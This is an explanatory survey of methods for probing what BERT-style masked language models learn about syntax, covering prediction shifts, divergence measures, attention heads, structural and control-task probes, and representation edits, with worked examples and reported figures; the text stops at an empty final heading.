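# Probing masked language models through shifts in their predicted word distributions

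## Masked word prediction and how a shift in it is measured

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing words in a text from the words on both sides of them. For each missing word, it returns a probability for every item in its vocabulary. Google researchers published BERT, the best-known model of this kind, in 2018. Facebook followed in 2019 with RoBERTa, which has much the same design but a better training recipe. Both are much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and people rarely use them to write text, but linguists and computer scientists still use them to study what a network can learn about language from text alone.

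One way to probe a masked language model is to edit a sentence and compare the model's predictions before and after. For example, if a researcher hides "flight" in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", BERT returns a distribution over the words that might fill the gap. If the researcher then hides "Denver" as well, the distribution at "flight" changes, and this change is a prediction shift. Measuring it requires no further training or labelled data, and researchers have read its size and pattern as evidence of what the model has learned about syntax and meaning. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on how they measure the shift.

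### How the model learns to predict

Most language models learn by predicting the next word. A network that sees the text on both sides of a position can't learn this way, because its input would already contain the answer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1950s research on readability. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In the paper's example, the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". The model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but sometimes receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence, and it must predict "hairy" in all three cases.

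The network passes the text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. At each layer, every position has a hidden vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version, which combines information from the whole passage. *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the last steps. The output layer multiplies the final hidden vector by a stored vector for each vocabulary item, which gives one score per item. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and these form the predicted distribution. The training penalty, which is calculated only at the picked positions, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the original token. A probability of 0.5 for "hairy" gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

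The two 10% shares are there because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary text, and a model trained to predict only at masks might do badly on text without masks. This problem largely doesn't affect prediction shifts, because researchers usually measure them at masks, where the model did most of its learning.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) kept BERT's masked-word task but changed much of the rest of the training. They drew new masks each time a passage came up, whereas BERT's training used each masked version about four times. They also dropped BERT's second task, judging whether one passage follows another, and used about ten times as much text.

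### Pieces of words

BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 items and RoBERTa's has about 50,000, far too few to include every English word. Common words have their own items, while rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, BERT receives "souvenir" as "so", "uven" and "ir".

This can spoil a measurement. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, examined a common method of scoring sentences, which masks each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the actual tokens. If only the "so" in "souvenir" is masked, the visible "uven" and "ir" make it easy to guess, and an unexpected word looks likely. Kauf and Ivanova got better scores by also masking the pieces of the same word to the right of the target. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge with 67,000 sentence pairs, the smaller RoBERTa rose from 85.4% to 86.7%. Masking the entire word at once penalized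 rare words too heavily and left RoBERTa at 85.4%.

The same leak should also make prediction shifts too small. When the rest of a split word determines the masked piece, an edit elsewhere in the sentence barely changes the prediction. Split words are common. In the simple sentences that Kauf and Ivanova used, BERT's vocabulary split 19.6% of the words and RoBERTa's split 40.3%. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which measures how hiding one word affects the prediction of another, masks all the pieces of a split word and averages the effect over them.

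Comparing models with different vocabularies is also risky. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) notes that perplexity-style scores are comparable only between models with the same subword vocabulary, although dividing by the number of words instead of tokens helps. The same caution seems right for shifts, since a shift of a given size may not mean the same thing in BERT as in RoBERTa.

### Why researchers mask the position they read

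If a researcher leaves "flight" in the sentence and changes "Denver" to "Boston", the model's output at "flight" will barely change, because it is mostly "flight" both times. The model learns to do this in training, where an ordinary token at a picked position is the right answer half the time and a random substitute the other half. Random substitutes seldom fit their surroundings, so a token that does fit is almost certainly the right one, and the model keeps its penalty low by repeating it.

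Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found signs of this in a masked model they had trained. They gave it unaltered text and estimated, layer by layer, how much information each position's vector held about the token there. The amount fell in the lower layers, as the vector took up information from the context, and recovered in the top two. Such estimates are rough for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, as they acknowledge, and their model was not BERT. But the pattern is what one would expect from the training task.

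The usual procedure is to mask the position of interest, record the prediction, make the edit, and record the prediction again with the first mask still in place. *Contextualized Semantic Distance between Highly Overlapped Texts* (Peng, Li and Zhao, 2021) adds up prediction shifts over the words that two sentences share, and gives an example with the word "heavy". If the word is left visible, the comparison is trivial because "heavy" is compared with itself. When it is masked, the leading candidates are "long" and "short" in one sentence and "large" and "wide" in the other.

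### Four choices behind every method

Methods that use prediction shifts can look quite different, but nearly all of the differences come down to four decisions.

Measuring a shift requires choosing how to edit the sentence: a word can be masked, deleted or replaced. Masking keeps the other words in place and marks where a word is missing. Ideally, the new prediction is then an average over everything that could fill the gap, though a masked model's predictions at different positions may not be consistent with each other. Deletion closes the gap by moving the later words up. This may leave an ungrammatical string, in which case the shift reflects the damage to the sentence as well as the loss of the word. Replacement can keep the sentence grammatical, but the shift depends on the substitute. In "flight through Denver", replacing "Denver" with "Boston" would have a very different effect from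 replacing it with "lunch".

Researchers also have to choose the words at which to measure the shift in predictions. They may measure it at a single word or at every unedited word (one present both before and after the edit). To save time, they may measure it only at the two words on either side of the edit, assuming that predictions for the nearest words change most.

The simplest quantity to compare is the probability of the actual word, such as the probability of "flight" with and without "Denver". This shows whether the edited word helped to predict the word that occurred, but it ignores what happened to the alternatives. Comparing whole distributions includes them. A third option is to compare the hidden vectors one step before the distributions, for instance by the straight-line distance between them. That distance gives equal weight to all 768 numbers in the vectors and so counts changes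 that barely affect any probability, which makes it an indirect measure of the prediction.

The last decision is whether to keep the readings separate or add them up. Separate readings form a table with one cell for each ordered pair of words, from which a researcher can try to build a parse. Filling the table for a seven-word sentence takes 28 runs of the model, seven with one word masked and 21 with two. Adding the readings up gives a single number for the whole edit, and the sum may weight words near the edit differently from words far from it.

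### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Let P be the predicted distribution before the edit and Q the one after it. Three measures of the distance between them recur in this research. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, with P as the weight:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

The sum runs over every vocabulary item w. The result is zero when P and Q are identical. It has no upper limit, because a word that is likely under P and almost impossible under Q makes the ratio very large. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. KL is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

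The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It can't exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats. The Hellinger distance works with square roots and runs from 0 to 1:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√P(w) − √Q(w))² )

In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of three words, and its prediction moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) after an edit.

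| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the first word's probability | 0.6 − 0.6 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln (1/3) | about 0.220 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.5 | about 0.052 nats |
| Hellinger distance | √0.3 − √0.1 | about 0.231 |

If the first word is the one in the sentence, a method that tracks only the actual word's probability gives zero, while the other three detect that the second and third words have changed places. The first method may be enough for testing whether the edited word helped to predict the actual one, but here it would miss a change in the kind of thing the sentence describes.

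The three non-zero results are on different scales, so a Hellinger distance larger than the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't indicate a bigger effect. KL is the same in both directions here only because two probabilities swapped. If the invented prediction had moved to (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) instead, KL would be about 0.152 nats in one direction and 0.079 in the other. The upper limits matter when researchers add up positions, because a single position where some probability falls close to zero can dominate a sum of KL divergences. The other two measures are bounded, so this can't happen to the same degree with them. Peng and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance for their similarity tests because it is bounded, and they chose KL for shortening sentences.

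### Trees, phrases and how to score them

Researchers test whether shifts follow grammar by comparing them with linguists' analyses. These analyses take two main forms, and *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) applies both to the Denver sentence.

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, except for the root, which has no head. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", the root is "prefer". "I" and "flight" depend on "prefer"; "the", "morning" and "Denver" depend on "flight"; and "through" depends on "Denver". The other form of analysis divides the sentence into constituents, which are nested groups of words that function as units. The constituents here include "through Denver", "morning flight", "morning flight through Denver", "the morning flight through Denver" and "prefer the morning flight through Denver".

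The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which a parse picks the right head. A crude parse that always picks the next word as the head is right about "I", "morning" and "through". That is three of the six links, leaving the root aside, for a UAS of 50%. If each word's head is the previous word instead, the UAS is zero. The undirected score (UUAS) counts a link as correct if it joins the right pair of words, in either direction, and is 50% for both parses. Since a parse can score fairly well just by linking neighbours, any tree that a researcher recovers from a model has to be compared with this baseline.

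UUAS is useful because linguists disagree about the direction of some links. Some treat "through" as the head of "through Denver", so "through" depends on "flight" and "Denver" depends on "through". This reasonable analysis, scored against Jurafsky and Martin's tree, misses two of the six links in UAS but only one in UUAS.

Constituents are usually scored with F1. Precision is the share of proposed constituents that are correct, recall is the share of correct constituents that the parse found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A parse that keeps splitting off the first remaining word also proposes five constituents below the sentence level. Four are correct, but the fifth, "flight through Denver", is wrong, and the parse misses "morning flight". Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 80%, again with no knowledge of grammar beyond a rule to always branch right.

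### One measurement from start to finish

Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, used prediction shifts to estimate how much a reader has to keep in mind partway through a sentence. Linguists have usually counted the pieces that the grammar still requires. After "The reporter who the senator who Mary", for instance, three verbs are to come. Kajikawa and colleagues measure information instead. At each point in a sentence, they mask everything from there on and record BERT's predictions. They then mask one earlier word as well, take the KL divergence at every later position, and add the results. They repeat this for each earlier word, and the total is the load at that point.

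In 30 sentences with clauses nested like the one about the reporter, the loads totalled 303 bits on average, against 251 bits for matched sentences whose clauses follow one another. The difference is a little over one standard deviation and in the right direction, since people find nested clauses much harder. Across 13,263 sentences of annotated English, the measure correlated at 0.34 with the grammatical count. Kajikawa and colleagues had expected a moderate correlation, because a word can help predict later words through its meaning as well as through grammar.

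The design has weak points. Adding up the positions treats the masked words as independent of one another given the context, which Kajikawa and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. The design also masks the whole rest of a sentence, whereas training masks only 15% of tokens. Kauf and Ivanova left a similar scheme out of their main comparison because BERT is known to generate poor text under it. The direction of KL is also a choice. Kajikawa and colleagues weight by the prediction with the earlier word visible, while Peng and colleagues, when they use KL, weight by the prediction from the edited sentence.

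### Large shifts and small ones

The modest correlation points to a difficulty for all of these methods. A large shift shows that the edited word affected the model's prediction at another position, but not why. The two words may be a verb and its object, they may often occur together, as "flight" and "Denver" probably do, or they may be next to each other. The edit may also have made the sentence so odd that predictions would have changed almost anywhere in it.

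Small shifts are also hard to interpret. In "the two dogs were barking", masking "two" may barely change the prediction at "were", because "dogs" already marks the subject as plural. That would not show that the model had failed to connect number words with verbs. A prediction may also be so nearly certain that no single edit can change it much. So we also need to ask what a small shift is evidence of, and whether it ever shows that the model has not learned a relation.

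## Attention maps, trained probes and edits to internal representations, 2018–2023

One way to find out why a prediction shift is large or small is to examine the network's internal values. Between 2018 and 2023, many researchers did this with BERT. Some read its attention weights, some trained small classifiers on its hidden vectors, and others altered the vectors and recorded how the predicted words changed. Most wanted to know whether the model represents grammar. Each method can mislead in a different way, and some of the checks they developed are also useful for prediction shifts.

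### Reading grammar from attention weights

The hidden vector at each position in BERT combines information from the whole passage, and attention is the operation that does the combining. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. The smaller version of BERT has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. An attention head computes three new vectors for each position, called the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values:

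α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The attention weight α_ij determines how much the value at j contributes to the output at i. The weights from any one position add up to 1.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether any attention heads consistently link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For each word in a set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. For example, in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", "flight" depends on "prefer", so the prediction for "flight" is correct if the head gives "prefer" the largest weight. The method requires no training, but scoring the predictions requires parsed sentences.

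No attention head did well on grammar as a whole, with the best one identifying 34.5% of the links, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Heads did much better on individual relations. All six links in the Denver sentence belong to relations that Clark and colleagues tested, if "through" counts as the syntactic head of "through Denver". The baseline in this table is the best fixed rule for each relation, such as "choose the word two places to the left".

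| Relation | Link in the Denver sentence | Best attention head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the – flight | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and object | prefer – flight | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and object | through – Denver | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | morning – flight | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Preposition and the word it modifies | flight – through | 66.7% | 61.8% |
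| Subject and verb | I – prefer | 58.5% | 45.5% |

Each figure is for the best of 144 attention heads, so a lead of a few points doesn't mean much. But leads of over 40 points, such as those for determiners and objects, are too large to result from picking the best head.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, obtained similar results with the larger BERT, which has 384 attention heads. The best head for objects found 86.4% of verb-object links, compared with 40.5% for a fixed rule and 12.9% for a BERT with random weights. The comparison with random weights shows that the pattern comes from training, not from the network's design. RoBERTa's best head for objects found only 69.3%, even though RoBERTa is generally the stronger model.

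Htut and colleagues also tried to extract whole trees. They treated one attention head's weights as the strengths of all possible links between words, and used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the largest total strength. Although they gave the algorithm the correct root of each sentence, the best trees were only slightly better than a parse that links every word to its neighbour.

The grammatical information may be spread over many attention heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser to combine the weights of all 144, and its UAS was 61. When the parser could also use a fixed vector for each word to set how much each head counted, it reached 77. A comparable parser with word vectors and the distances between words but no attention weights reached 58. Attention therefore added a good deal. However, this method needs labelled trees for training and is open to the same objections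 as other trained probes.

### Why a large weight may have little effect

An attention head's output is a weighted sum, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. What the head adds may also make no difference to later layers. Clark and colleagues found a likely case of this in BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to separators. They calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change the loss for masked-word prediction. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators had very little effect. They suggest that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply. For example, the head that links objects to verbs attends mostly to separators when the word isn't a noun.

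The vector at "Denver" in a middle layer also contains information from the words around it, so an attention weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word "Denver".

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights can often be changed substantially without altering a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this work, but reply that their aim is to discover what a model has learned, and that finding an attention head that tracks objects is important even if the model doesn't always use it. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that BERT relies on the head to predict words.

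A recent experiment compares attention directly with shifts in prediction. Masked diffusion language models write text by starting from a row of masks and filling in several at a time. This can cause errors when the words depend on each other, because the model chooses each one without taking the others into account. Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether attention between two masked positions indicates such a dependence. They used two models, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. At various points during generation, they took the masked position where the model was most confident and recorded the attention to it from seven other masked positions. They then filled in that position and measured how much the prediction at each of the seven shifted, using KL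 divergence.

Attention predicted the shifts only moderately. When Sahin and colleagues ranked the seven positions by attention and by KL divergence, the average correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.44, depending on the model and task. Across all the pairs together, multiplying attention by the model's uncertainty about the filled-in word raised the correlation from 0.28–0.55 to 0.78–0.84. It makes sense that uncertainty matters, since filling in a word the model was already sure of gives it little new information. But uncertainty is the same for all seven positions at any one point, so it can't improve the ranking among them. The correlations may be higher largely because surprising words cause larger shifts, whatever the attention.

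### The structural probe

A trained probe tests for grammar in the hidden vectors instead. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's vectors contain entire dependency trees. Their probe is based on the number of links between two words in the tree, which can be very different from their distance in the sentence. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is right next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is much further away in the sentence but only one link away.

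The probe consists of a single matrix B. It multiplies the difference between two words' hidden vectors, h_i and h_j, and takes the squared length of the result:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B until these numbers are as close as possible to the distances in trees drawn by linguists. If d_T is the distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s, the quantity to minimize is:

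Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

BERT's weights stay fixed throughout. For a new sentence, the researcher calculates the estimated distance between every pair of words and finds the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A similar probe uses the squared length of Bh_i to estimate each word's distance from the root, which gives the links a direction.

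Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason. In the Denver sentence, "the", "morning" and "prefer" are each one link from "flight" and two links from one another. Ordinary distances can't reproduce this, because two words that are each 1 unit from "flight" and 2 units apart must be on opposite sides of it, and no third word can be 2 units from both while staying 1 unit from "flight". With squared distances, each word can be 1 unit from "flight" in a direction at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2, as the tree requires.

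On *Wall Street Journal* text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links (UUAS) from the larger BERT and 79.8% from the smaller one. Linking every word to its neighbour gives 48.9%. On a more demanding baseline, a network with random weights that mixes information between words without having learned how, the probe reached 59.8%. That network's design differs from BERT's, but the result suggests that only about 23 of the 34 points between the larger BERT and the adjacent-word baseline come from what BERT has learned. The probe needed only a small part of the space, since scores stopped improving once B mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in the larger BERT.

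As Hewitt's post points out, a probe tests only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract. A high score therefore doesn't settle whether BERT has learned syntax.

### Control tasks

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it may learn the task from the labels and use the vectors only to identify the words. For instance, it could learn that "walk" is usually a verb and label it correctly without any information about its role in the sentence.

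Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe has memorized its labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the test to part-of-speech labels. It describes how the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabels the whole corpus to match. If "walk" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge can't help predict these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

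Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer at labelling parts of speech, and about as accurate. The probes with a hidden layer were more accurate at predicting dependency links. They could be made more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most common way of restraining them, often failed to do this. Dropout switches off random units during training.

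Selectivity relies on the assumption that the model's vectors contain nothing that helps with a control task's random labels, so that all the credit for predicting them goes to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap would make the probe the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Each random label depends on which word it is, and the vector of a visible word usually contains that information. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easily the word can be identified, and selectivity is best for comparing probes on the same vectors.

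### Jabberwocky probing

Another doubt is whether syntactic probes detect syntax. If a sentence contains "dog", "chased" and "cat", the meanings of the words make it fairly easy to guess which ones belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words with suitable endings, and kept the small grammatical words. "The old dog chased the cat" might become "the blenk dwinth glorped the thrasp", which has the same syntax tree but almost no meaning.

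The structural probe and the perceptron probe were trained on ordinary sentences, then tested on both ordinary sentences and sentences with invented words. The perceptron probe learns to make its best tree match the correct one rather than to get all the distances right. Its UUAS fell on the invented words by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses each word and its position but no information about the other words.

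Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by how well its distances correlated with those in the correct trees. They compared the probe with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a parse that links neighbouring words.

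These results show that the probes relied partly on meaning, but not that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, so they may have failed on unfamiliar vectors that still contained the structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about BERT. They say that a fair test would require training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, but they had too few invented words to do this. They also note that undirected trees are easy to predict, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees and some are much more common than others.

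Prediction shifts face a similar problem, since hiding "dog" may change the prediction at "chased" simply because dogs often chase things.

### Amnesic probing

Even if a probe finds syntax, the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Bert Forgets How To POS* by removing a property from BERT's hidden vectors and checking whether its word predictions got worse. They called the method amnesic probing.

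Elazar et al. (2021) first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as the part of speech, from the vectors in BERT's last layer. They then projected the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace. If W is the classifier's matrix and P is the projection, WPh = 0 for every vector h, so the classifier can no longer use the vectors to tell the labels apart. A new classifier may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the process until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and compared its predictions with the originals.

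Any damage to the vectors might make the predictions worse, whichever property was removed, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words, which was about 57% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
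| Part of speech, 45 types | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Type of dependency link | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The effect was clearest for 12 parts of speech. Removing information about them lowered accuracy by over 23 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 2 or 3. Elazar and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the predicted distributions before and after the removal, which was 3.36 for parts of speech and 0.45 for random directions. A prediction shift makes the same comparison, but the edit is to a sentence instead of a vector. When they gave BERT the part-of-speech labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the procedure had probably not destroyed much else that mattered.

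We can conclude very little from the result for dependency links, because the procedure had removed practically all of the vectors' 768 dimensions and random removal did exactly as much damage.

The finding about phrases attracted the most interest. When the words were visible, a probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that information can be easy to decode even if the model doesn't use it at that stage. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing it affected BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample.

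This conclusion should be a little weaker for masked words. When a word is visible, BERT can largely copy it and has little use for phrase boundaries. When the word was masked, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT makes some use of the information. The test also covers only the last layer and only information that a linear classifier can find. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

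### Counterfactual embeddings

Removing a property from a model's internal representations shows whether the model needs it. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) instead changed the property to see whether the model's prediction would change to match. They used ambiguous sentences with one masked word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Both readings are grammatical, so changing from one to the other shouldn't create nonsense.

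They trained a probe to predict a sentence's syntax tree from the hidden vectors in a given layer. Then they adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the tree they wanted. They called the results counterfactual embeddings, because they represent what the vectors might have been if BERT had parsed the sentence differently. The remaining layers processed these vectors as usual and predicted the missing word. If the probe's output had changed but BERT's predictions had not, this would have suggested that the probe was detecting information BERT doesn't use.

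Tucker and colleagues tested 243 sentences of this kind on a version of the larger BERT. A three-layer probe for distances in the tree, otherwise like Hewitt and Manning's, gave the best results. Editing the representations to match the tree for the "were" reading made plural verbs more likely in several layers, including 6 to 14. The method also worked on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb such as "immediately" fits one reading and a word such as "she" fits the other. Edits using probes for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, even though those probes predicted depth well.

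Changing the model's internal representation while keeping the input words the same gives stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The results also complicate the advice to keep probes simple. Hewitt and Liang had found simple probes more selective, but the probes with several layers were better than the linear one at finding changes that affected BERT's predictions.

The same method had no consistent effect on a BERT model further trained to answer questions. For example, the model was given the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. Changing the tree to one in which "who were desperate" describes both groups should have made the model more likely to include the women in its answer, but it didn't. Tucker and colleagues thought this model might not use syntax, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

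### Dropout probes

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues showed how using a probe to edit a hidden vector can miss a real effect. If the vector contains two copies of the same information about the syntax tree, the probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other. Gradient descent then changes only the copy that the probe reads, and the model's prediction stays the same.

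To test whether BERT's vectors contain such copies, they estimated how much information each half of a vector gives about the word's depth in the tree. For the original BERT, the first half gave 2.2 nats, the second gave 2.6, and the whole vector gave 2.7. If the halves had held different information, the total would have been about 4.8. These figures are estimates from a neural network, but the gap between 2.7 and 4.8 is large.

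Tucker and colleagues used dropout, hiding a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step. The probe then couldn't depend on any one copy and had to learn to read all of them. With 40% of the vector hidden, changing the tree had larger effects on the original BERT, and probes for depth worked too. The question-answering model also began to respond, most strongly to sentences about coordination. This was partly because the probes were trained for longer, which revealed a small effect even without dropout. Dropout made the probes less accurate at finding trees, so their accuracy was a poor guide to how useful they were for editing.

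Tucker and colleagues then used the edits to help the question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", the verb "were" shows that the keys are green. Changing the vectors to match the correct tree improved the model's answers to questions about such sentences. However, very large edits made the answers worse when they used the probes with the most dropout. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits produced vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

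In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed any probability by more than 1 percentage point. Both models answered that the second sentence followed in every test case. They may not use syntax for this task, or their answers may have been too certain to change.

Redundancy also affects sentence edits. In "the two dogs were barking", both "two" and "dogs" show that the subject is plural, so masking only one leaves the other as a cue. Masking both words is the nearest equivalent to a dropout probe.

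### Reconstruction probing

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Probing*, also edited representations, but without training a probe. They measured how much the hidden vector of one word reveals about the other words in its sentence. For "Buddy chased Cookie", they ran the model on the full sentence and saved the vectors for "Buddy" at every layer. Then they ran it again with the other two words masked, and at each layer replaced the new vector for "Buddy" with the saved one. The model then predicted "chased" and "Cookie" using the information in the saved vectors.

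They compared the probability of each word, p, with its probability q when every word was masked and the model had no information about positions. The measure is the log odds ratio:

LOR = ln( (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) )

If the probability of "chased" rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the result is about 2.3.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 10,000 sentences with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The saved vectors rarely revealed the exact words, with the original word among the model's ten most likely candidates only 22.1% of the time for BERT and about 8% for the other two. But the vectors made the right words more likely, especially nearby words and those with a direct grammatical link to the visible word. Auxiliary verbs and their main verbs, as in "is sleeping", predicted each other particularly well.

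Kim and colleagues repeated the test without the saved vectors, giving the model only the visible word and its position. The predictions were often just as good, so the test is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT stores grammatical relations in its hidden vectors. The saved vectors helped BERT in some cases, such as predicting the other pieces of a split word, but in RoBERTa and DistilBERT they generally made no difference or made predictions worse. When the saved vectors made predictions worse, the two words often formed a common pair, such as "according" and "to" or "grand" and "prix".

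Most of the apparent grammatical effect came from which words tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues don't conclude that context is useless to these models, because a sentence with all but one word masked is very unlike their training data. But comparing results with and without this masking is a good check on any claim that one word's effect on another is grammatical, since it shows how much of the effect is due to the word's identity alone.

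Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, found better agreement between trained probes and predictions. They examined BERT's masked-word predictions layer by layer, and their results largely matched what probes had indicated about where linguistic knowledge appears. They also found that which layers encode syntax and meaning depends on the kind of word.

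### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods with ones that edit the sentence, such as perturbed masking, whose impact matrix records how much hiding each word affects the prediction of each other word.

| Method | What it touches | Supervision | What it can establish | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attention | Nothing | None to read the weights, but parsed sentences to choose and score attention heads | The weights match a grammatical relation | A large weight has little effect on the output | The relation is spread over many attention heads |
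| Trained probes | Nothing | Labelled sentences | A given kind of probe can recover the property | The probe has learned the task itself or relies on word meaning | The information is in a form that the probe can't read |
| Representation edits | Hidden vectors | Usually labels, to find what to change | Changing this part of the vector changes the prediction | The edit removes related information or creates an abnormal vector | The edit misses a second copy of the information |
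| Sentence edits | Words in the input | None to measure the shift, but usually parsed sentences to interpret it | One part of the sentence affects the prediction at another | The words are merely associated or adjacent, or the edited sentence is odd | Another word supplies the same information, or the prediction is nearly certain |

Reconstruction probing fits only partly into the third row, since it changes hidden vectors but needs no labels to do so.

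Sentence edits don't need a trained probe, so a probe can't have produced the result. They also show an effect on the model's output, which neither attention weights nor a probe's accuracy can do. But they can't change how the model reads a sentence while keeping its words the same, which Tucker and colleagues did with "was" and "were". Replacing "the dog" to force one reading would also change the meaning. Applying both kinds of method to the same sentences is therefore useful. Researchers have done this with "so … that" sentences, comparing trained probes with affinity, a measure based on predicted distributions.

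### Controls in recent probing studies

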